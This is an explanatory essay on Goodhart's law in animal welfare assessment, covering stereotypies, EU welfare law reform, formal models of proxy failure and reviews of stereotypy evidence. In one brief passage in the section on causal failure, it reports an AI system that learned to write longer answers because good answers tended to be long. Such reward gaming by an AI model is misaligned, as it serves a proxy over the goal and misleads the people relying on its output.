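# Goodhart's law in animal welfare: what happens when welfare indicators become targets

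## How animal welfare is measured and what Goodhart's law says

Animal welfare is how well an animal's life goes for the animal. Nobody can observe it directly, so farmers, inspectors, breeders and scientists rely on welfare indicators, such as wounds, stress hormones or unusual behaviour. Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary economics, holds that a measure tends to become less informative about a goal once people stand to gain from improving the measure. It is relevant to animal welfare whenever a law, label or payment gives people a reason to improve a welfare indicator.

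Suppose a mink on a fur farm used to pace its cage for hours but has stopped. It may be content, or it may now lie inactive in its nest box all day, no better off than before. An inspector who counts pacing mink will record an improvement either way.

This kind of pacing is a stereotypy, a repeated, unvarying behaviour with no apparent function. Another example is a sow repeatedly biting the bars of her crate. Stereotypies are a type of abnormal repetitive behaviour, a category that also includes less uniform acts, such as a parrot plucking out its feathers. Researchers have long used stereotypies as a sign of poor welfare but disagree about how good a sign they are.

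### What counts as welfare

Researchers have usually meant one of three things by animal welfare. Some mean the animal's feelings, such as pain, fear, boredom and pleasure. Others mean health and biological functioning, so that an animal fares well if it grows, resists disease and copes with its surroundings. A third group means natural living, the idea that animals thrive best in conditions like those their species evolved in. The review *Compliance standards for dairy cattle welfare in European countries* names this idea as one influence on the public's wish for animal-friendly farming. Many current definitions combine all three, including the one in *Integrating physiological indicators and Precision Livestock Farming to support European animal welfare*.

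An animal can do well on one criterion and badly on another. A hen in a clean cage may carry fewer parasites than one that ranges outdoors, yet never scratch the ground or bathe in dust. An inactive mink that has a good coat and rears a large litter does well on functioning, regardless of how it feels.

The choice of definition also affects how serious the Goodhart problem is. If welfare is good functioning, a wound is itself bad welfare, and a farm with fewer wounds has better welfare by definition. If welfare is a matter of feelings, a wound is only evidence of bad welfare, though strong evidence, and a farm can improve the evidence without improving how its animals feel. From here on, welfare means mainly how the animal feels over time. The philosopher Browning (2023) uses the word in the same sense in *Validating Indicators of Subjective Animal Welfare*, and points out that anyone who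 counts feelings as even part of welfare will still have to measure them.

### Feelings as a hidden target

Browning calls feelings a "hidden" target of measurement. Scientists also use indicators for other reasons. Socioeconomic status is a construct with no single quantity behind it, and biodiversity is real but expensive to count. Scientists can check a biodiversity indicator by doing the full count a few times and seeing whether the two move together. They can't check an indicator of a goat's distress this way, because they can't measure the distress directly and can only compare one indicator with another.

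To get round this, Browning proposes that researchers start by assuming, from what they know about the species, that some change in conditions, such as better food, improves an animal's life. They make the change and check whether a candidate sign of welfare, such as a call or a hormone level, changes with it. Then they repeat the test with a different assumption, for instance that the animal benefits from the company of its own species. If the sign changes both times, it is more likely that it tracks welfare than that two unrelated assumptions have misled researchers in the same direction. Researchers can then use that sign to help test others. Browning objects that researchers tend to stop after one round, in which they expose animals to a presumed stressor, record what changes, and from then on treat those changes as signs of stress.

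Browning distinguishes between causal and effect indicators of welfare, a distinction that is important for Goodhart's law. Causal indicators are things that affect an animal's feelings, such as adequate food and water or freedom from disease. Effect indicators are things that feelings affect, such as the level of cortisol (a stress hormone) in the blood or whether an animal approaches or avoids something. Both kinds vary with welfare as long as nobody manipulates them. Improving a cause should also improve feelings, but changing an effect directly may leave feelings as they were. For example, a drug that blocked the release of cortisol would lower a frightened animal's cortisol level without making it less frightened.

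Browning's tests cannot rule this out. They show that an indicator changes with welfare when experimenters vary conditions such as food, company or handling. An indicator that passes every test can still fail when breeders select animals for low values of it, or when farm managers are paid to reduce it, because those changes differ from the ones tested.

### Looking at the animal or at its surroundings

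Farm assessors also divide indicators into resource-based and animal-based measures. Resource-based measures describe what the farm provides, such as the size of the enclosure or the number of drinkers. Animal-based measures describe the animal itself, such as whether it has lameness or foot pad dermatitis (sores on the underside of a bird's feet). The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) includes both conditions in *Welfare assessment of turkeys on farm*, advice it wrote to support a possible EU law on turkeys.

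Animal-based measures can capture causes of poor welfare as well as effects, although Browning more or less equates them with effects and equates resources with causes. An assessor observes lameness in the animal, but a lame cow hurts because of her foot, so lameness is a cause of her pain. A farm that cures lameness has removed a source of suffering, whatever its motive. Nobody thinks a mink is miserable mainly because it paces, so a farm that eliminates pacing may have removed only a symptom.

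Assessors used to look mostly at housing. In *Optimising the selection of welfare indicators in farm animals*, Day, Ben Haddou and colleagues (2025) describe the shift towards animal-based measures. They say the main reason for it is that welfare belongs to the individual animal and not only to the system that houses it. According to *A framework for a comprehensive animal welfare label*, welfare can differ widely between farms with the same housing, and even between farms in the same resource-based certification scheme. A shopper can learn from the EU's compulsory egg label (enriched cage, barn, free range or organic) what a type of housing makes possible, but not how the hens on a given farm fared.

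Practice has changed less than opinion. *Animal Welfare Certification Schemes in a Knowledge Society* cites a 2022 EU comparison of 28 certification schemes. Only one used animal-based measures alone, and most indicators in the rest were resource-based. For *Selection of Animal Welfare Indicators for Primates in Rescue Centres*, researchers asked experts to judge 62 candidate indicators for a full audit of capuchin monkeys, 32 of them animal-based. The experts agreed on 28, of which 20 concerned resources or management. The researchers suggest that experts favour such measures because they look more objective, take little training and stay constant, whereas a monkey's behaviour changes with the time of day and the weather.

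Cost is another reason assessors use few indicators. Day and colleagues compiled 382 indicators for seven farm species, far more than any inspector could score in a visit, and wrote an algorithm to pick small sets that cover many welfare problems. The most sought-after are "iceberg indicators", single signs that each reflect many aspects of welfare. The standard example is a pig that reaches slaughter with its tail intact. Nobody docked the tail and no other pig bit it, so the farm was presumably run well enough to prevent biting. That inference is sound as long as good husbandry is the only practical way to deliver an intact tail. Five experts rated the material for the algorithm on three points: how severe each welfare problem was, how easily a farm could mitigate the hazard, and how easy each indicator was to use. None of these ratings covered how easily a farm could improve an indicator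 without improving the animal's welfare. That hardly matters for a research survey, but once money depends on the result, a short list of indicators that each stand for many things is likely to be gamed.

### How far EU reform relies on indicators

The European Union is rewriting its farm animal welfare law, and the European Commission has wanted to include indicators from early on. In June 2025 Olivér Várhelyi, the commissioner responsible, told a conference that the Commission was considering "an approach based more on outcomes", The Brussels Times reported in *Animal welfare*. The call for evidence that summer asked for data on indicators and digital monitoring for poultry, pigs, cattle and meat rabbits, according to the European veterinarians' federation (FVE) in *Revision of the EU legislation of on farm welfare*.

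A public consultation followed in the autumn. Agroecology Europe's *Contribution to Consultation on Modernisation of Animal Welfare Legislation* (2025) reproduces the Commission's questionnaire with the organisation's answers. In the questionnaire, the Commission cites interest across the livestock industry in using indicators to gain flexibility and simplify compliance and enforcement. It asks how far indicators would help to enforce the rules, benchmark farms against one another and monitor member states. A farmer has more at stake in a number that an enforcement officer reads than in one that feeds a national statistic, and so has more reason to manipulate it. Agroecology Europe answered that the success of benchmarking would depend on who did the judging, and it wanted independent bodies to do it. The consultation drew more than 190,000 responses, mostly from citizens, and FVE reports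 wide agreement that animal-based indicators are useful.

In July 2026 the European Commission's *EU strategy on livestock* scheduled a proposal on laying hens and broilers (chickens kept for meat) for the end of 2026 at the latest. The proposal is to cover the phasing-out of cages, "practical on-farm welfare indicators", an end to the systematic killing of male chicks, and equivalent requirements for imports. A similar proposal on pigs is due by the second quarter of 2027.

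How much legal force the indicators would have was still undecided in early December 2026. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) reported provisions from a leaked draft, and these are mostly rules about housing and practice. New or refurbished egg units would have to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect, and existing cage farms would have twelve years to convert. About 135 million hens, just over a third of the EU flock, lived in enriched cages in 2025. The text, which the Commission was due to present on 9 December, could still change. Judging by these provisions, the reform centres on a ban on one type of housing, which is clearly a resource-based rule, with indicators alongside it.

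Goodhart's law may take effect sooner in a less noticed part of the strategy, which would tie money directly to measured results. The Commission is developing a voluntary "sustainability compass" that would assess farms on results and gradually move away from requirements. It wants farmers to be able to use their results to enter contracts that reward improved animal welfare.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

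Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, coined the law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the proceedings the next year. Central banks had found steady statistical relationships involving the money supply and had begun to use them to guide policy. Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In a recollection reposted as *Goodhart's Law (2018)*, Goodhart describes this as a humorous, throwaway line, though the observation behind it was serious. An oil shock and a property boom would have upset some of the relationships anyway, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the quantities that the authorities had chosen as targets.

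This can happen without anyone cheating. A question-and-answer text from Lancaster University gives a hypothetical example in which policymakers restrict the sale of wedding rings to slow population growth. People marry without rings and have children without marrying, so births continue much as before and the earlier correlation between ring sales and births disappears.

Most people quote a shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities (page 308, according to FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*). Part of her point, as Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* recounts, was that the more everybody expects good exam results, the less the results distinguish one candidate from another. This can happen even if the students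 really have learned more. Similarly, if every farm in a scheme cured its lame cows, buyers could no longer use a lameness score to tell which farm was better, even though the cows would be better off.

Campbell's law, from the social scientist Donald Campbell, is that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more prone it is to corruption and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with noticing the problem before Goodhart did.

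Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell predict different things. Goodhart predicts that a statistical relationship will break when someone tries to use it for control. Strathern predicts that any measure that becomes a target will lose its power to inform. Campbell adds that the activity itself gets worse, which for a farm would mean that the audit leaves the animals worse off than no audit. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, remark that people have stretched the name "Goodhart's law", perhaps to the point of ambiguity, and they separate several mechanisms under it, which formal models make precise.

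Goodhart's own wording is false if taken literally. Unintended Consequences quotes the economist Noah Smith's example of hand-washing. People who wash their hands more have less communicable disease, and this correlation held when governments made food workers wash their hands and taught hand-washing in schools, because washing prevents disease. Hand-washing is what Browning calls a causal indicator. For the same reason, an incentive to cure lameness is more likely to improve welfare than an incentive to reduce pacing. The qualifier "tend to" in Goodhart's sentence matters, and whether a given welfare indicator fails as a target, like the monetary ones, or keeps working, like hand-washing, has to be checked case by case.

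Central banks could see when the money supply stopped tracking prices and incomes, which they measured separately. Animal welfare can't be measured directly, so it is harder to tell when an indicator has stopped tracking it. An improvement in the indicator doesn't by itself show whether the animals' lives improved.

### Poor from the start, or spoiled by the reward

A misleading indicator may have been misleading before it became a target. Manheim distinguishes the problem of choosing a metric close to the real goal from the distortion caused by using that metric. Some invented figures for mink show the difference.

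Suppose a farm has 200 mink, half of which pace. Welfare is poor in 80 of the 100 that pace and 30 of the 100 that do not. Pacing is then an imperfect but useful proxy, a measure that stands in for a goal that is hard to observe. Now the farm earns a bonus for every mink that does not pace, so it puts obstacles in the cages that make pacing impossible but change nothing else. The farm gets a perfect score, but 110 animals still have poor welfare. A mink that does not pace used to have a 30 per cent chance of poor welfare and now has a 55 per cent chance, the same as any mink on the farm, so pacing no longer helps identify which animals have poor welfare. This is proxy failure, in which the link between proxy and goal weakens because somebody rewards the proxy or selects for it.

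If instead 55 of the 100 pacing mink and 55 of the 100 still ones had poor welfare at the start, the bonus would produce the same perfect score and the same 110 animals with poor welfare. But pacing would have carried no information about welfare even before the bonus, so the bonus could not have made it less informative, and Goodhart's law would not apply.

At the end the two farms look identical, and only records from before the bonus can distinguish them. They also need different remedies. The second farm needs a better indicator. On the first, a better indicator will also become unreliable if the bonus simply moves to it, so someone has to either change what the farm earns money for or keep a held-out measure, which assessors record but never reward, to check the rewarded one against. Critics of welfare audits often confuse the complaint that an indicator was always poor with the complaint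 that rewarding it made it poor. If a study finds only a weak link between an audit score and the state of the animals, and has no earlier figures to compare, its results can't show which complaint is right.

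## Theory of how a welfare measure fails when it is rewarded

Nobody can pay a farm for welfare itself, so any reward has to be for something an inspector can see. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) give a general account of what tends to happen when such a proxy is rewarded. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, they compare cases from economics, education, neuroscience and evolutionary biology, and argue that one mechanism lies behind all of them.

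### Regulator, goal, proxy and agent

"Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails" describes a regulator that pursues a goal by giving agents feedback based on a proxy. The dead rats come from Hanoi in 1902. The French colonial government (the regulator) wanted fewer rats (the goal), so it paid residents (the agents) for each rat corpse and later for each tail (the proxy). Residents handed in thousands of tails. Live rats without tails then turned up around the city, and some people bred rats for the bounty.

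An agent doesn't have to understand the scheme. When a breeder keeps only the mink that pace least, the breeder is the regulator and the mink are the agents. The mink don't intend to deceive anyone, but over generations the farm ends up with whatever kind of mink paces least. When a label pays a bonus for mink that don't pace, the agent is the farmer, who can plan how to earn it. Rules against cheating may restrain the farmer, but they don't change which mink the breeder's selection favors.

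A measure can become a target without anyone announcing it as one. According to *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, any proxy in a competitive social system becomes a target for the competitors. For example, if a ministry publishes lameness figures purely for information, they become a target as soon as dairies compete on them.

John and colleagues name two conditions for pressure towards proxy failure: feedback based on the proxy must have consequences for the agents, and there must be ways to raise the proxy that do little for the goal. They add that actions that raise only the proxy often seem to require fewer resources than actions that also serve the goal. Rewarding a proxy can also draw effort away from other work that serves the goal. A dairy that earns a bonus for low lameness may take workers off jobs that help the cows but don't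 affect the lameness score, such as putting up shade in summer.

Rewarding a proxy doesn't always make it fail. Some proxies are so closely tied to the goal that nobody can fake them, and sometimes competition at a higher level, such as between firms, punishes those who try. John and colleagues give the example of a sales department that inflates its revenue figures with an accounting trick. If the trick hurts profits badly enough, the firm goes bankrupt, so its managers have a reason to stop it. Welfare schemes have much less of this protection. Eggs from miserable hens can sell under a welfare label for years, because shoppers don't see the hens or suffer the poor welfare themselves.

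*Animal Welfare Science, Performance Metrics, and Proxy Failure* (Browning and Veit, 2023) applies the scheme to the authors' own field. Animal welfare science began in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when many scientists still thought it unscientific to talk about animals' mental states. To win respect, its researchers allied themselves with veterinary science and physiology and chose indicators that looked objective, such as heart rate and glucocorticoids (stress hormones such as cortisol). In Browning and Veit's reading, the goal is to improve animals' lives, the proxies are these stress markers, and the agents are scientists, industry professionals and policymakers. They see no single regulator, since feedback comes from consumers, ethical concern and the industry's need for public acceptance. They contend that these incentives made stress markers worse proxies for welfare, and that the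 focus on stress is partly why the field neglected positive experiences for so long.

The history is plausible, but the measure may have been incomplete from the start. *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* (Braganza, John and colleagues, 2024), a reply to commentators, calls a failure "open" when the proxy was poor to begin with and "closed" when rewarding it has made it less accurate. The reply counts stress markers as a closed failure and describes "(sad) cows with low cortisol" whose keepers feel they have done their job. But Browning and Veit give no earlier figures for comparison, so open failure explains the case equally well. Relying more heavily on a proxy may help in an open failure but tends to make a closed one worse.

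### Four ways the link can break

John and colleagues describe who responds to what. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways the link between proxy and goal can then break: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure needs nothing more than an imperfect measure. Suppose a buyer picks farms by audit score, and each score is the farm's true welfare plus an error:

measure = welfare + error

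Suppose a farm's score is its welfare plus an independent error, and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The best estimate of the farm's welfare is its score multiplied by welfare's share of the total variance, which here is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. A farm that scores 2 points above average therefore has an expected welfare only 1 point above average. The other point is, on average, luck, perhaps because the auditor came on a good day. About 8 per cent of farms with that score have below-average welfare. With a less accurate audit, whose error has variance 4, a farm with the same score has an expected welfare only 0.4 points above average.

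This variant is fairly harmless. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, says it seems the easiest to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount the score accordingly. The buyer still does best to choose the farm with the highest score. The online essay *Constructing Goodhart* argues more generally that if a proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, raising the proxy still improves the goal on average. The buyer gets lower welfare than the score indicated, but the animals are no worse off.

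In extremal failure, the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Among healthy dogs, those with lower cortisol are often calmer. But a dog with Addison's disease, whose adrenal glands have failed, has hardly any cortisol and may be dangerously ill. A kennel that rewarded ever lower readings would eventually reward the disease. *Embedded Agency* compares extremal failure to extrapolating a trend past the data, and notes that it is harder to anticipate than regressional failure because the change is sharp.

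*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes causal failure, in which a proxy and a goal are related but changing one may not affect the other. Cows with dirty flanks often have wet bedding, so clean flanks are a reasonable sign of a comfortable barn. A farmhand who hoses the cows down before every inspection improves the cleanliness score, but the cows still lie on wet bedding. The farmhand may believe that this helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an AI example of the same problem, in which a system learns to write longer answers because good answers tended to be long.

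Adversarial failure occurs when someone uses their knowledge of the rule to game it. A manager who learns the date of an audit can move lame cows to another barn beforehand. Managers with the most lame cows gain the most from doing this, so the worst farms' scores are inflated the most. These errors can do much more damage than chance errors on the day of the audit.

### When choosing higher scores lowers welfare

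In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) asked mathematically when over-optimising a measure is merely useless (the weak law) and when it is harmful (the strong law). Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) refined the answer in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, as in the audit example, and represent optimisation as keeping only the cases that score above a cut-off and continually raising that cut-off.

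They define four outcomes. With no Goodhart effect, the measure still tracks the goal among the top scorers, and the goal's expected value rises to its maximum. In the benign case, the measure gradually stops distinguishing between the top scorers, but the expected value still rises to its maximum. In the weak case, the expected value never exceeds some level below its maximum. In the strong case, the expected value falls to its minimum, so the highest scores belong to the worst cases.

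The outcome depends partly on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how often extreme values occur. Human height has light tails, since nobody is ten times as tall as anybody else, while wealth has a heavy upper tail. A very high score usually comes from whichever component produces extremes more easily. Suppose first that goal and discrepancy are independent. If both have light tails, the outcome is benign. If only the goal has heavy tails, there is no Goodhart effect. If only the discrepancy has heavy tails, the outcome is weak, and it gets worse as the tails get heavier. If both have heavy tails, the outcome depends on whose tails are heavier.

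In welfare audits, a heavy-tailed discrepancy would mean that a few farms had found a trick that earns a very high score without improving the animals' welfare. The more farms there are, the more likely it is that the top-scoring farm is using such a trick.

The outcome also depends on whether discrepancy and goal are related. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case of strong failure in which the discrepancy has heavy tails and large discrepancies go with low values of the goal. For one setting of their model, doubling the cut-off divides the expected goal by four. With a somewhat lighter tail, the same doubling divides the expected goal by sixteen. Lighter tails therefore make the collapse faster in this case, which is the opposite of what happens when discrepancy and goal are independent.

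They also find that if both distributions are bell curves, a relation between them doesn't change the benign outcome. That result assumes that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, and for animal welfare the assumption may not hold. Let *a* be the variance of welfare, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, which is negative when the score flatters the worst-off. The expected welfare of a farm is then its score multiplied by

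(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, this gives the earlier multiplier of one half. If the error varies more than welfare does, with *b* = 4, and *c* = −1.5, the multiplier becomes −0.25, even though neither welfare nor the error has heavy tails. A farm that scores 2 points above average then has an expected welfare half a point below average, so a conscientious buyer who picks the top scorers harms animals.

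If the most deprived animals give up and lie still, an inspector who counts pacing would record a false null, meaning that welfare is poor but the indicator doesn't show it. These false nulls would be concentrated among the animals that are worst off. Whether this happens is an empirical question.

These theorems describe choosing from an existing population, as a buyer chooses among farms or a breeder among this year's animals. They don't cover a farm that alters its cages in response to the reward, and Majka and El-Mhamdi say that they left adversaries out. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that under strong optimisation the strong case is plausibly the default and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. But the paper is about general-purpose AI, which developers optimise far harder than any auditor puts pressure on a farm.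 Its argument also relies on nobody having characterised the gap between proxy and goal. People often know a good deal about that gap for welfare indicators, for instance that lameness hurts and that clean flanks are only a sign of dry bedding.

### What the measure leaves out

An accurate measure can also cause harm if it covers only part of what matters. *Constructing Goodhart* uses the old story of a Soviet nail factory that was judged on the number of nails it made, and so made tiny, useless ones. A factory with a badly designed mould could probably have made both more nails and better nails by fixing it. But the essay argues that most real organisations have already made the improvements they can make without sacrificing anything, so pushing one measure further means giving up something else.

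Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell turned this idea into a model in 2020. In their model, a state of the world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. More of any feature is better, but features cost resources and resources are limited. The proxy counts only some of the features. They prove that when somebody maximises the proxy, every feature it omits ends up at its lowest possible value. As long as an omitted feature is above its minimum, cutting it frees resources for a feature the proxy counts.

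In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth (2026) asks when this result should worry anyone, and gives a small numerical example that also works for hens. Let *x* be a flock's health and *y* its opportunity to dustbathe and forage, with welfare equal to *x* + *y*. Neither can go below zero, and the farm's budget requires that 2^*x* + 2^*y* be at most 20. Welfare is highest, at about 6.64, when *x* and *y* are both about 3.32. A scheme that pays only for health leads the farm to raise health to 4.25 and provide no opportunity to dustbathe or forage, so welfare is only 4.25.

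The omission is realistic. The Food Ethics Council, a British charity, describes dustbathing and foraging as important behaviours that still lack a practical measure.

How bad this is depends on where the farm began. Take a farm that scores 2 for health and 2 for dustbathing, with money to spare. It can raise health to 4 without reducing dustbathing, which lifts welfare from 4 to 6. After that, it can improve health only by reducing dustbathing, and gaining the last quarter-point of health means losing 2 points of dustbathing. An official who watched only the health score would see progress throughout. The hens end up slightly better off than they started, at 4.25 instead of 4, but hens on a farm that began at 3 and 3 end up clearly worse off.

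Neth uses the first of these farms to argue against Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's claim that, under a technical condition called Compactness, maximising the proxy eventually does harm. Neth objects that their theorem shows this only if the omitted features can fall far enough, and sometimes they can't. Compactness also rules out any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, though proxies can plainly fail on such views too. Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds when every best feasible state includes more than the minimum of some omitted feature. If it holds, maximising the proxy never gives the best result. Actual Balance holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and any feasible state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today's. If it holds, maximising the proxy eventually does worse than leaving things alone.

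Actual Balance seems the right test for a welfare payment, and its result can differ between farms. Hens in bare cages already have no chance to dustbathe, so a bonus for health can't take that chance away. Free-range hens can dustbathe, and a large enough bonus for health alone would give their owner a reason to prevent it. The same payment scheme could therefore help the caged flock and harm the free-range one.

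The model also gives a reason to combine housing rules with payments for results. Suppose the law requires enough litter to keep *y* at 3 or above, and the scheme still pays only for health. The farm now settles at a health score of about 3.58, and total welfare is 6.58, very close to the best possible 6.64. The rule maintains dustbathing even though the scheme doesn't pay for it. This assumes that providing litter leads to dustbathing, which it won't if the litter is wet or caked.

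Neth's results concern the long run. They don't show how quickly things go wrong, and a farm that earns a small bonus may stop trying to raise its score long before it has sacrificed anything important. The model also leaves out strategic behaviour, such as a manager hiding lame cows.

### Four ways a score can improve

Most of these mechanisms fall under one of four ways to improve a single welfare score. The farm can meet the animal's need, which is the only one of the four that is sure to help the animal. Somebody can use breeding or drugs to make the animal react less to the same need. The farm can block the behaviour, for instance by putting an obstacle where the animal used to pace. Or somebody can change the record, by hiding animals or writing down a false figure.

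Suppose, as an invented example, that the amount of stereotypy an animal shows equals its deprivation multiplied by its reactivity, meaning how strongly it responds to deprivation. At the start, deprivation is 10 and reactivity is 1. A buyer who pays for less stereotypy might end up paying for lower reactivity instead of lower deprivation.

| | Deprivation | Reactivity | Stereotypy score | Cost |
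|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Better housing | 4 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Breeding | 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 13 |

A buyer who sees only the score will choose breeding, which gives a lower score than better housing and costs less than a third as much. This involves no cheating, but it leaves the animals as deprived as before.

Whether they suffer as much as before depends on what reactivity is. If it affects only how much distress an animal shows, its distress is still 10 and breeding has hidden most of it. If it affects how much distress the animal feels, distress has fallen to 3 and breeding did more good than housing would have. Distress could also be somewhere between 3 and 10. Breeding is better for the animal than housing only if it lowers felt reactivity below 0.4, and we can't tell from the stereotypy score whether it has. The same question arises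 for real animals in experiments that selected mink for low stereotypy.

Breeding also weakens the case for better housing. Before breeding, new housing would have cut the score by 6 points at a cost of 10, or about 1.7 per point. After breeding, the same housing cuts it by only 1.8 points, or about 5.6 per point. A farm that compares costs this way will probably never build the housing.

An assessor can tell the two farms apart by putting a few animals from the original stock into each kind of housing. These animals still have a reactivity of 1, so they will score 10 where only the breed has changed and 4 where the housing has changed. Blocked behaviour and false records need other checks, such as removing the obstacle in the first case or arriving unannounced in the second.

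### Whether several indicators are safer than one

Browning and Veit propose using more than one proxy. They think a few carefully chosen proxies, each representing a different aspect of welfare, could stabilise the system because together they have a direct causal link to welfare.

John and colleagues are less hopeful. They describe a "proxy treadmill", in which agents find a way to inflate a proxy, the regulator demands more of it or adds another, and the agents inflate that too. In their example from biology, pregnant primates and horses once used a hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos then evolved to make a mimic of the hormone, mothers came to require more of it, and embryos now produce enormous amounts. Browning and Veit reply that the cycle is unlikely to go on forever in welfare science.

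Even if it did, a treadmill can still bring improvement. John and colleagues themselves mention drug companies and their regulators, who repeatedly outwitted each other during the twentieth century while medicines became much safer.

The arithmetic from the audit example helps show when Browning and Veit are right. Averaging four measures, each equal to welfare plus its own independent error of variance 1, partly cancels the errors. A gain of 2 in the average then implies an expected welfare gain of 1.6, compared with 1 for a single measure. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining metrics for a similar reason. But if all four measures share the same error, the expected gain stays at 1.

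Shared error is a danger with animals because pacing, startling, distress calls and cortisol might all depend on reactivity. If they do, breeders who cut reactivity to 0.3 will improve all four, and an auditor will take the agreement between them as confirmation that welfare has improved. A smaller set of indicators would be safer if it included something that breeding for calmness doesn't affect, such as foot sores or the amount of dry litter. Indicators should be chosen so that no single easy action can improve all of them without improving the animals' lives. Browning and Veit don't name a set that meets this condition.

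Braganza and colleagues concede that using several proxies can reduce the risk of failure or slow it down, because the weaknesses of one may offset those of another. But a regulator who has to rank farms consistently must in effect combine the indicators into a single number, and farms can then try to raise that number. A label that adds up twelve scores is still one proxy, and a farm will improve whichever scores are cheapest to improve. Requiring a minimum on each score would make it harder to improve only the cheapest ones. Neth adds that a set of proxies can still miss whatever nobody can measure.

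Manheim suggests ways to make a set of indicators harder to game. Before adopting a metric, a scheme can imagine how people will exploit it. For welfare, that would mean asking how a farm could improve each indicator by breeding, blocking or hiding. A scheme can also keep the metric secret, choose it at random, or choose it after the event. An inspector could draw a different handful of the 382 indicators that Day and colleagues compiled for each visit, and a farm would find it hard to prepare for all of them except by looking after its animals. Manheim warns that people may not trust a scheme whose rules they can't see. A farmer who loses a bonus over an indicator drawn that morning may well think the scheme unfair, and a voluntary scheme can't lose many farmers and still work.

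## What reviews of the evidence say about stereotypies as a welfare sign

Rewarding a low stereotypy score backfires if the animals that rarely stereotype are the worst off. Two reviews of animal studies, both co-written by the animal welfare scientist Georgia Mason, suggest that this is sometimes the case.

### A sign that points both ways

Mason and Latham (2004), in *Can't stop, won't stop*, estimated that more than 85 million farm, laboratory and zoo animals perform stereotypies. They also reviewed studies that compared different conditions, such as barren and enriched cages. In about 68 per cent of cases, the conditions that caused more stereotypy also lowered welfare by other measures. Among reports that compared animals living in the same conditions, however, about 60 per cent linked more stereotypy with better welfare, and only about 20 per cent linked it with worse welfare.

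In *Assessing the Validity of Abnormal Repetitive Behaviours*, Mason and Kitchenham (2025) report that the 68 per cent comes from 196 studies and the 60 per cent from 54 of 90 reports. Of the other 36, 20 linked more stereotypy with worse welfare and 16 found no clear link. The method was crude because it counted a small study as much as a large one and a slight effect as much as a strong one. Some of the 90 reports followed a single animal through a bout of stereotypy. If a horse's heart slows while it bites its crib, the bout may be calming, but that doesn't show that crib-biters fare better than neighbouring horses that don't crib-bite.

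The two results are compatible. A bad cage makes most of the animals in it worse off and makes some of them pace, but those that pace may still be better off than those that don't.

### Coping, habit and temperament

Mason and Latham discuss four possible reasons for this pattern. An animal may get something from the behaviour that its cage doesn't provide, which they call "do-it-yourself enrichment". For example, calves that lose their mothers early often suck on objects, and the ones that suck more tend to have slower heart rates and rest more. Repetition may also be soothing, whatever the movement (a "mantra effect"). These two ideas make up the coping hypothesis, that stereotypy helps an animal bear a poor environment.

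The other two reasons explain why stereotypy can fail to reflect how an animal feels now. The behaviour may have become a habit that persists after the animal's conditions improve. Or the animal's brain may no longer control behaviour normally, so that it generally struggles to stop whatever it is doing, a problem known as perseveration.

*Stereotypies and Suffering* (Mason, 1991) had already pointed out that some animals respond to bad conditions by becoming active and others by becoming inactive. Mason and Kitchenham use this to propose an alternative to the coping hypothesis. Pacing may not help mink at all, and the mink that pace may simply be the ones the cage distresses least, while the most distressed ones hide.

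Both accounts predict the same correlation, but they differ on the effect of preventing the behaviour, for instance with a collar that stops a horse crib-biting. If the coping hypothesis is right, the horse loses a source of relief, whereas under the rival account it may lose very little. Under either account, a breeder who selects against stereotypy or a farmer who culls the animals that pace is removing the better-off animals wherever the correlation holds.

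The biologist Marian Dawkins takes the coping hypothesis further. In a 2021 passage that Mason and Kitchenham quote, she accepts that some stereotypies indicate poor welfare but argues that others are part of how an animal copes and "no more indicative of poor welfare than a chicken drinking".

Mason and Kitchenham reply that if stereotypy fully made up for a bad cage, animals would be as healthy there as in a good one and wouldn't mind which they lived in. But animals mostly avoid the housing that causes stereotypy when they can choose something better, and laboratory rodents in barren cages die younger. Bank voles were an exception in one unreplicated experiment, where they became indifferent to more natural enclosures as their stereotypies developed. The reviewers also point out that prisoners pace, and nobody thinks this makes prison harmless to them.

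This is good evidence against the view that stereotypy usually cancels out the harm of a bad cage. It is weaker evidence against Dawkins's claim, which was about only some stereotypies, because most of the experiments averaged over whole groups, as Mason and Kitchenham admit. A proper test would examine the stereotyping animals separately to see whether they still prefer the better cage and still die younger in the worse one.

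### Five tests of validity

In their 2025 review, Mason and Kitchenham considered the wider question of whether abnormal repetitive behaviour of any kind is a valid sign of poor welfare. Like Browning, they looked for agreement between tests that rely on different assumptions.

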